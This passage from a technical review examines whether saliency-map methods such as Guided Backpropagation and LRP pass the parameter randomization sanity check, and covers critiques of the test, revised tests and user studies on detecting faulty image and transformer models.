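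The maps are insensitive only to changes in the upper layers. Randomizing VGG-16's first convolutional layer blurs a Guided Backpropagation map, and a viewer might well notice. The claim that such methods can't detect model contamination at all is therefore too strong.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, object that nobody needs a heat map to detect re-initialized weights, because they make the predictions wrong and monitoring the loss and the usual performance metrics is sufficient. They think explanations are useful mainly for models that are right for the wrong reasons, which ordinary metrics miss. The 2020 paper concedes in its appendix that accuracy would reveal the damage, but says its aim was to test whether attributions can distinguish between models with different parameters.

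The objection is convincing whenever labelled test data are available. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network with a random last layer classifies only about 0.1% of images correctly, and a small test set would be enough to reveal the damage.

A map that changes when the model is damaged may still not reveal the damage, because the user normally has no map from the undamaged model to compare it with. A method could, for example, seed a random number generator with the model's weights and display the resulting noise. Any change in the weights would produce a completely different picture, so the method would pass the parameter randomization test, but a user couldn't tell from a single picture whether the weights were right. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that passing the randomization tests is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

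### A wrong final layer and no labels

Without labels, a user can't detect damage by measuring accuracy. For example, the healthy toy cat-and-dog network gives the input $(2, 1)$ a logit of 5 for cat and 2 for dog. Suppose a loading error replaces the cat row of the last layer with $(-1, 1, 4)$ and the dog row with $(2, -1, 1)$. The logits become −2 for cat and 5 for dog, so the network predicts "dog". The softmax probability of the predicted class even rises, from 95% to 99.9%.

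| Map for the predicted class | Healthy network (cat) | Damaged network (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | (4, 1) | (3.3, 1.7) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (2, 3) |

Under the z+ rule, the first input has the larger score in both maps, and a deeper network would make the maps even more alike. With gradient times input, the larger score moves to the second input. But a user who sees only $(2, 3)$ can't tell that the scores should have been $(6, -1)$.

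A user can label an ordinary photograph of a cat by looking at it, but it is harder to label a medical scan whose diagnosis may take months to confirm. An invariant method can fail to reveal that the model is damaged. The more serious risk is that its map still outlines the right part of the body, and the user may then trust a meaningless prediction more than they would have without a map.

Several checks work better than heat maps and need no labels. The simplest is to save the logits for a few images when the model is known to work, then recompute and compare them before each use. The model's confidence can also reveal the fault. Suppose the last layer has 4,096 inputs of typical size 1, and a bug replaces its weights with random values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The logits then have a standard deviation of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.64$. The largest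 of 1,000 such logits is about 2.1, which gives the predicted class a probability of about 0.65%. Larger random weights would hide this sign, as in the toy network.

The distribution of predictions can also reveal damage, because a model with random weights in its last layer may predict some classes far too often. The inputs to that layer have passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative and tend to have a large part in common across images. Random weights turn this common part into a fixed advantage for some classes.

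A damaged model's weights can also look unusual. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how to find irregular models without input data, using the mean, spread, histogram and singular values of their weights. The report is about backdoors that attackers plant, but a freshly re-initialized layer could plausibly stand out in the same way.

Comparing heat maps makes more sense when someone has changed a model on purpose. The outputs and weights should differ after an update, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a fault. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares attributions from the old and new versions to describe how the model's behaviour has changed. The old version provides the healthy reference, but a method that ignores the upper layers would miss any change made only there.

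### Misleading backgrounds

The other contamination tests led to a different ranking of the methods. For the background test, the researchers trained a network with five convolutional and three dense layers to distinguish birds from dogs. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

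The researchers compared each map with two masks. The plain mask is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the same method's map for the background alone. The scores are SSIM values averaged over 190 images:

| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
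| DeconvNet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| PatternNet | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| LRP-SPAF | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Most of the methods that failed the cascade score about as well as the gradient here. This is possible because the misleading backgrounds also affected the lower layers, which the invariant maps depend on. A method that fails the parameter randomization test can therefore still be useful for some faults.

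The weighted mask is weak evidence, however, because it comes from the method under test. Since the background pixels are the same with and without the animal, a method that just copied the image would score well even for a network that ignored the background. A high score shows that the method treats the background consistently, but not that the network relied on it.

The problem is obvious with SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad, which have the lowest scores on the plain mask and the highest on the weighted one. Squaring values or taking their variance tends to produce a map with a few bright pixels and the rest near zero. If a background region has an average value of 0.03 in the map and 1 in the plain mask, the brightness factor of SSIM alone limits the region's score to about 0.06. The weighted mask is also near zero in most places, so it matches the map almost everywhere.

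The plain mask avoids the circularity, but the results lack a comparison with a network trained on ordinary backgrounds. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a score of 0.6 comes from the network's reliance on the background and how much comes from the method's tendency to highlight it.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

For the label test, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained on its correct label and one from a network trained on the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, including the gradient. Evidently, a method can be sensitive to the weights and still not reveal this fault.

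Similar maps may sometimes have been correct, though. The network with flipped labels had a training accuracy of 93.2%. If this counts agreement with the flipped labels, and the network fitted all the correctly labelled images, it learned the wrong label for only about a third of the mislabelled ones. Its prediction for the other two thirds would not have changed, so their maps should not have changed either.

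Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, looked more promising for this fault. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled images, the researchers had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find them, whereas finding a given image by checking in random order would take about 50%. They caution that this needs much more testing. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests influence methods on CIFAR-10 with 5% to 40% of the labels wrong, and finds that the results depend on which kind of influence the tester measures.

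The out-of-distribution test used Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes. The researchers compared the map from a network trained on clothes with maps from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. They changed the model and kept the input the same, whereas a real user would have one model and an unfamiliar input. The test therefore shows whether a map from the wrong model could be mistaken for one from the right model.

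A viewer could often spot a damaged model from its heat map. Gradient maps had an SSIM between 0.57 and 0.70, although their rank correlations were within 0.003 of zero. The paper summarizes the results as visual similarity without similarity in ranking, but Guided Backpropagation is an exception. Its SSIM was at least 0.80 with all three wrong networks, and its rank correlation reached 0.51 with the digit network. A viewer would be unlikely to notice from such a map that the network had not been trained on shirts.

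### What people did with the maps

The researchers also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The model was a ResNet-50 that classified ten breeds. It was either normal or had one of four faults: a random last layer, random training labels, misleading backgrounds, or test images of breeds it had never learned.

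The participants firmly rejected the model with the random last layer because its predictions were wrong, but they rarely mentioned the maps. The same was true for random labels and unknown breeds. The researchers note that the dog task may have encouraged this, since people who know the breeds can check the predictions themselves.

Misleading backgrounds were the one fault where the maps seemed to matter. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The mean ratings varied with the method:

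| Method | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. So a method can pass the parameter randomization test and still fail to help users identify a fault.

The study tested only these three methods, which the researchers selected partly because they had done well in the randomization tests. It therefore can't show whether an invariant map misleads people about a random last layer. It also had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't measure how much the maps added. (Its figures for random labels contain an error. SmoothGrad has a median of 2 and a mean of 1.31, which is impossible on this scale because a median of 2 requires a mean of at least 1.5.)

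### Faults that nobody knows to look for

In the background test, the researchers knew what to look for. Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know this, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, each of which appeared only in images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In normal networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

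The table gives SSIM scores for the tag in X-rays of children's hands. The first two columns compare maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The last column compares the faulty network's maps of untagged images with the normal network's maps of them. A user who doesn't know about the tag would probably look at untagged images.

| Method | Faulty network, tagged images | Normal network, tagged images | Faulty against normal, no tag |
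|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation highlighted a known tag best, but it also highlighted the tag most strongly when the network ignored it. A detector has to respond differently to the two networks, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than either alone. That difference is 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.09 for the gradient. In a similar test with dog breeds, the gradient's score was higher for the normal network, 0.76 compared with 0.71. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation was no worse than the others for a known tag, and none of the methods separated the networks well.

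The method did worst when the tag was absent. Its maps from the faulty and normal networks had an SSIM of 0.75, about twice that of the other methods, and the methods ranked in the same order on the knee X-rays and dog photographs. We would expect this from a method that mostly redraws the image, although maps with many near-zero pixels also tend to have a high SSIM.

All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people and warned some of them about possible misleading signals. No type of explanation led people to conclusively reject the faulty model without the warning, and only TCAV did with it. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines with example images. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people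 who saw no explanation, so the maps may have made them slightly more cautious.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. But even if a method produces different maps for faulty and normal networks, it may not help a user who has only one network and doesn't know which kind it is.

### Do highlighted shortcuts prove anything?

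In a well-known success for heat maps, clustering the maps of many images revealed that a classifier had used photographers' watermarks to recognize horses, according to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025). In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map highlights a watermark because the network relies on it or merely because it stands out.

They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher dog score than a random cat image, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became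 equally common in both classes.

The maps barely reflected this difference. In all three cases, pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

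The methods included DeconvNet and LRP-αβ, but also Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε, which respond to the upper layers. When Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, while LRP-ε gave it less importance. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ seem to follow edges, and LRP-ε seems to follow pixel values, which matches the causes of image-like maps in the randomization tests.

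The scores used absolute values, so they could not show whether the watermark counted for or against a class. Signed maps might separate the networks better. Every method gave the useful watermark slightly more importance than the useless one, but the difference is too small for a user to judge from a single map.

The horse watermark was still a real discovery, because the researchers also checked how it was distributed across the classes. A heat map can suggest that a network relies on a watermark, but confirming this requires a further test, such as removing the watermark and seeing whether the prediction changes. An audio experiment showed the same limitation. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), an explanation method achieved an average AUC of 0.92 at locating a cough that researchers had planted as a misleading clue to a speaker's emotion,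 but it also gave the cough some importance in a network trained on clean recordings.

A heat map can sometimes reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, even in images that lack it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognize cars by a white square in the top-left corner of the training images. On test images without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner in 92% of Grad-CAM maps and 56% of gradient maps. The square had always appeared in the same place, which makes the pattern easier to see, but the book warns that these tools work "only if you know to check".

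Even a perfect heat map can reveal a flaw only if someone inspects an input that the flaw affects. Idahl and colleagues trained a text classifier on film reviews after removing all the negative ones that contained the word "movie". The classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on test reviews containing it fell to 47.5%, about the level of chance. Fewer than 3.3% of the test reviews contained the word. At that rate, someone who inspects explanations for 20 random reviews has at most a 49% chance of seeing one that contains it, and would need to inspect about 69 for a 90% chance.

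Some newer tools summarize maps over a whole dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) records the average saliency of each labelled segment, such as sky or grass, and finds shortcuts that hardly affect accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings across three models. Both make rare faults easier to find, but they have the same weaknesses as the maps they summarize. If the maps ignore the last layer, averaging them gives no information about that layer.

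## What a failed randomization test proves

A network with random weights in its last layer makes meaningless predictions, so a map that explains the prediction should change when those weights are randomized. When a method's maps stay the same, Sixt and colleagues conclude that the method can't explain predictions faithfully. This is a stronger claim than saying its maps can't reveal a damaged layer, because it also applies to maps of an undamaged network.

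Critics of the test agree that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. But they argue that randomization changes the network less than it appears to, that the similarity scores favour noisy methods, and that the usual test images can make any two maps look alike. They also point out that some of the methods that fail do very well on a different kind of test.

### Good results on occlusion tests

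*Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, by five of LRP's original developers and one colleague, compares the two kinds of test. The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each heat map, they took the 30 image regions with the highest average scores and replaced them, one at a time, with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. With regions of 15 by 15 pixels, this changes about 13% of a 224 by 224 image. The better the map, the faster the network's softmax score should fall.

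Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three in the top-down cascade.

A defender of the randomization test can accept that a method fails it and still scores well on occlusion. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs contain one object and the other 10 contain two. A method that outlines every object, whichever class it explains, finds the right object in the 90 simple photographs and in about half of the others, or about 95 in total. A method that responds to the upper layers but produces noisy maps might find the right object only 85 times. The first method would score higher on occlusion, even though re-initializing the last layer wouldn't change its maps at all. A map can therefore locate important pixels in most images without showing what the upper layers do with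 them. Occlusion would test this better if it used photographs with several objects and measured each class separately.

Blurring may also favour Guided Backpropagation. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns an edge of 1, 1, 5, 5 into 1, 2.3, 3.7, 5, but it leaves a uniform row of 5s unchanged. A map that follows edges therefore selects the regions that blurring alters most. The comparison doesn't include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control.

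The paper acknowledges that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that the result depends on how the tester alters the image. Sarpong and Commey describe a broader problem that Tomsett and colleagues reported in 2020. Several popular measures of faithfulness agreed only weakly with one another, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of unnatural images with a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the pixels that a method scores highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than when the tester removes pixels at random. It fell less for Guided Backpropagation, although that method does well when testers blur regions without retraining the network. It also fell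 less for Integrated Gradients, which does respond to the upper layers.

ROAR isn't decisive either, because the retrained network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. If the removed pixels trace an object's outline, the retrained network may even be able to identify the object from the gaps. Removal tests therefore can't invalidate the randomization test's result, and a good result on a removal test doesn't show that a method uses the upper layers.

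### How much survives the cascade

*Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* also offers an explanation for the conflict. It writes the network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ contains the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ contains the upper layers, whose weights $\theta_R$ the tester randomizes. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomization, so the two maps will have something in common.

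The researchers randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 with five different random seeds and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish, a golf flagstick and the features of a face stayed visible in the maps, while a lake surface and grass kept low scores. The lake and grass already had low scores in a map of the activations at layer 12.

This argument implies a minimum similarity for every faithful method. The gradient, for example, is also zero at a pixel that $\phi$ ignores. So the argument can explain why maps keep some resemblance, but not why some methods keep much more than others.

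Randomizing one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits correlated with their original values, because most of the signal bypassed that layer through skip connections. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's output hadn't changed much either. Anyone who randomizes a single layer of such a network should therefore check how much the logits changed before calling a stable map a failure. This defence of a stable map doesn't apply to randomizing the classification layer, which gives every class new weights, or to VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

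The paper's most general argument concerns the size of the activations just below the randomized layers. Suppose every activation in a group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in a group $X_S$, and a neuron above receives both groups through random normal weights with mean zero. If the total contribution of $X_L$ is positive, the probability that $X_S$ contributes even more is at most

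$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}} \right),$$

where $|X|$ is the number of activations in a group. With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is 3.2%. If the weak group has 100 times as many members, it rises to 25%. Using activations from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, the researchers found that the probabilities were generally low. Strongly active regions are therefore likely to dominate the output even after the layers above become random, and a faithful map should continue to highlight them.

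The theorem concerns the size of the contributions to a single neuron. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so a strong feature that supported the class before randomization may count against it afterwards. According to the paper, the problem is worst when testers compare absolute scores.

In the toy cat-and-dog network, an attribution map can change a lot even when the neuron with the strongest activation still has the largest effect on the output. The two active hidden neurons have activations of 3 and 1. Replacing the cat row $(1, 2, 5)$ with $(-1, 1, 4)$ changes their contributions from 3 and 2 to −3 and 1, so the first neuron still has the larger effect. Gradient times input changes from $(6, -1)$ to $(0, -2)$, so the largest absolute score moves from the first input to the second. The z+ map changes from $(4, 1)$ to $(-2, 0)$, and its largest absolute score stays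 on the first input. Both methods have the same surviving activations, so these only partly explain the z+ rule's stability, and the rank-1 theorem explains the rest.

The paper also objects that a network with random upper layers is unlike any model people use, so it is unclear what the test measures. However, a tester can ask for the map of a different class without altering the network, and many of the methods that ignore random upper layers also ignore this change. These methods therefore have the same fault when applied to the trained network.

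### Noise and the similarity score

The other half of the argument in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* is about methods that pass. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps. If that covariance can't be negative, the expected score is lowest when it is zero, and then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \leq \frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps and $c_2$ is SSIM's small constant. Two maps of random noise meet this condition, so a method that ignores both the network and the image can get an almost perfect result. The paper proves similar statements for rank correlation and for the squared difference between rescaled maps.

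Noise also lowers the score of a map that has real structure. Suppose a method always produces the same picture $S$, whatever the upper layers contain, plus noise that is different for each network. If the picture has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of $v$, the correlation between two maps is

$$\frac{1}{1 + v}.$$

With $v = 3$ the correlation is 0.25, so the method would appear to pass even though the only part of its map that a viewer could recognize hasn't changed. This matters for gradient maps because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so quickly from one input to the next that they resemble white noise. This apparent noise does depend on the weights, so the gradient's sensitivity is real, but the part that changes may be useless.

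Noise can only lower the similarity between maps, so it can help a method pass but can't make it fail. The paper accepts this use of the test, but recommends treating the result as a yes-or-no answer to whether randomization affects the map, not as a way to rank methods that pass. An SSIM of 0.3 isn't necessarily better than one of 0.5, but a value near 1 still needs an explanation.

### Tasks that make the maps alike

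Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make the maps for a trained network and a random network similar. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the trained network's map should highlight the digit, and the random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps are then alike even if the method is faithful to both networks.

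They describe the problem with a causal graph. The task $T$ determines which images $X$ the tester uses and what the trained model $M$ learns, and both the image and the model affect the map $S$. The task therefore links the model to the map by a second route, through the images. To isolate the model's own effect, the tester has to compare the trained and random models separately for each task, and then average over the tasks from which the image could have come:

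$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The original test includes only natural tasks, such as recognizing digits.

Yona and Greenfeld add a task in which half of the digits are missing their bottom half and the network has to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. Suppose the tester chooses between this task and ordinary digit recognition with equal probability. Every digit in the ordinary task is complete, but only half are complete in the new one, so a complete digit has a 2/3 probability of coming from the ordinary task.

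To see how the formula works, we can reduce each map to two numbers, the average score in the top half of the digit and the average score in the bottom half. Suppose the random network and the digit classifier both give $(1, 1)$, while the network that checks for completeness looks only at the bottom and gives $(0, 1)$. Then

$$\Lambda(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-1, 0) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\, 0\right).$$

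With the ordinary task alone, the model would seem to have no effect on the map, but the new task shows that it does. In the actual experiment, Guided Backpropagation maps from the completeness network clearly differed from those of a random network.

In another experiment, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In a third experiment, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In both experiments, plain and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, but maps from random networks did not single it out. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

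The experiments show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the model, but not that it depends on the upper layers. The trained and random networks differ in every layer, and the method responds to the lower ones, according to the corrected version of the 2018 result. A bug may also explain part of the puzzle. It affected the maps in the original paper, which Yona and Greenfeld rely on for the claim that trained and random networks give the same Guided Backpropagation maps.

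A sharper experiment would train one set of convolutional layers and put two classifiers on top, one for digits and one for shapes. If Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for one classifier and the shape for the other, it must be using the upper layers. The theory of image recovery predicts nearly identical maps for both classifiers.

Yona and Greenfeld are right to be wary of photographs with one centred object, which also made class insensitivity harder to notice. They note that with their custom tasks, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish one method from another.

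### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Besides the survival of lower-layer features and the effect of noise, they object to how the original implementation removes the signs from each map and rescales it by its extreme values, which vary greatly between methods. In a map of 10,000 pixels where one scores 20 and the rest score 1, dividing by the maximum reduces the rest to 0.05. They prefer to divide by the square root of the average squared score, which is 1.02 here and leaves the rest at 0.98.

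Their Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomization test) removes noise before the comparison. The tester makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each copy with the original and the randomized network, and compares the two averages:

$$q = \rho\!\left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i \right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the original network's map for copy $i$, $\hat{e}_i$ is the randomized network's map, and $\rho$ is a similarity score such as SSIM. The researchers recommend 50 copies because using more changed the results little. In their main experiments, they randomized the layers from the bottom up.

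As expected, gradient maps became much more similar after averaging, while Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If independent noise with $v = 3$ had been the only cause, averaging 50 maps would have raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.94 and almost closed the gap. This comparison is rough, because noise in nearby copies of an image may not be fully independent. Even so, averaging removed only about a tenth of the gap, which suggests that most of the difference between the methods has another cause.

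Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps. It measures how disordered the scores are before and after the tester randomizes the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i.$$

The tester sorts the map's scores into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the fraction of pixels in bin $i$. If a map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of three others, its entropy $\xi$ is 0.94. If the map from the random network spreads its pixels evenly over the four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and $q = 0.47$. A faithful method should produce a large positive $q$, because a random network has nothing meaningful to explain.

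This test reverses part of the original ranking by placing Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. However, it doesn't test for upper-layer invariance, because it randomizes every layer and a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. Shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave its entropy unchanged. The test also puts gradient methods at a disadvantage, because the entropy of a noisy map starts high and has less room to rise.

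Purely random scores rank lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them. No method was best on every task.

The researchers also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after tiny disturbances to the images or the model and should react to severe ones. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average over four groups of attribution methods:

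| Data and network | Efficient MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

One of the new tests had the highest score in each of the 16 comparisons, but the gains on ImageNet are very small. Reliability also doesn't show that a test measures the right property.

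According to Hedström and colleagues, the output of every method they examined changed to some degree, so every method passes the yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the model's parameters. A method can pass this test and still ignore the last few layers.

### How researchers use the test now

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications with metrics for evaluating explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They conclude that the field lacks both standard procedures and a consensus on which metrics to use. Two of the earlier surveys they list treat randomization and faithfulness as separate categories, which fits the evidence that a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

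In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey consider the test necessary but not sufficient. They mark Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet as failing and the gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP-ε as passing, and warn that the outcome depends on the software, the network and the data. Their table credits the DeconvNet failure to the 2018 paper, but according to Sixt and colleagues, that paper reported only Guided Backpropagation as failing.

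*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that the conflict with removal tests also occurs in newer networks. It tested a version of LRP with $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first, where lower is better, this version scored 6.97 and the gradient scored 8.08. Yet after the researchers randomized every layer, its maps kept a higher rank correlation with the originals than any other method's. The discussion of these results uses rank correlation and edge histograms instead of SSIM, although *Hidden Monotonicity*, from the same year, still reports all three.

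| Network, with all layers random | Method | Rank correlation (absolute) | Edge-histogram correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LRP with $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 |

These numbers can't show whether a method ignores the upper layers in particular, because no trained layer is left. LRP-ε, for example, responds to the upper layers of VGG-16 but still appears in the table. It closely resembles gradient times input, so part of the remaining similarity probably comes from the pixel values.

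The paper also proposes comparing the backward calculations instead of the maps. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the logit towards the pixels, in which the attribution rule sets the probability of each step. If $P_A(\zeta)$ and $P_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities that two networks give to a path $\zeta$, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{P_A(\zeta)\, P_B(\zeta)}}.$$

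The distance is 0 if the two networks give every path the same probability and 1 if they have no possible path in common. In the cascade, it rose as soon as the first layer became random and levelled off near the value for two fully random networks. Across images, the distance had almost no relation to the similarity of the maps, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

The four-layer z+ example shows how this can happen. Its old top layer sends 70% of the relevance to one neuron and 30% to the other, and the new one sends 10% and 90%. Since the lower layers are the same, only the first step of the walk differs, and

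$$H = \sqrt{1 - \left(\sqrt{0.7 \cdot 0.1} + \sqrt{0.3 \cdot 0.9}\right)} = 0.46.$$

The routes change considerably, but the final map changes direction by less than 2°. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore states that the maps still fail the test. The distance helps locate where the information disappears, but someone who sees only the heat map still can't recover it.

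## Randomized models as a control for other kinds of explanation

The parameter randomization test applies a control that works for any interpretation tool. A researcher runs the tool on a trained model and on a model that has learned nothing, then compares either the outputs, such as heat maps, or scores meant to measure how good those outputs are.

### Attribution rules for transformers

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers let each token take in information from the others. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write one attention step as

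$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

The layer computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens' current activations, and $d$ is the number of entries in each row of $Q$ and $K$. Row $i$ of $V$ contains the values for token $i$, and $A_{ji}$ is the weight on that row in the sum computed for token $j$.

LRP needs a special rule here because both factors of $AV$ depend on the input. CP-LRP holds $A$ fixed and sends all the relevance to $V$. AttnLRP gives half to each factor and passes the half for $A$ through the softmax to $Q$ and $K$. Ignoring the small stabilizing constant, AttnLRP gives the value $V_{ip}$ the relevance

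$$R_{V_{ip}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\, R_{jp},$$

and CP-LRP uses the same formula without the factor of one half.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP both keep negative relevance, because attention weights are positive but values can have either sign. Suppose a token attends equally to two others with values of 6 and −2, so its output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, CP-LRP assigns the two values 3 and −1, and AttnLRP assigns them 1.5 and −0.5. The linear layers use LRP-ε, which also keeps negative relevance.

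A later version, DynamicLRP, applies rules to single operations such as additions, so it needs no special code for each type of network. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) used LRP-γ in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They set $\gamma = 0.001$ in the linear layers, which makes the rule almost the same as LRP-z. In the convolution that reads the image, they set $\gamma = 130$, which leaves negative weights almost no influence. That convolution handles each patch of 16 by 16 pixels separately, so it can determine the detail within a patch but can't erase differences between patches.

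The rank-1 theorem therefore doesn't apply to these methods, and we expect their maps to respond to the upper layers, much as LRP-ε maps do. This is only a prediction, since products of signed matrices can converge too. The measurement on ViT-B/16 in *Playing the Network Backward* used a different rule, LRP with $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$, and randomized every layer.

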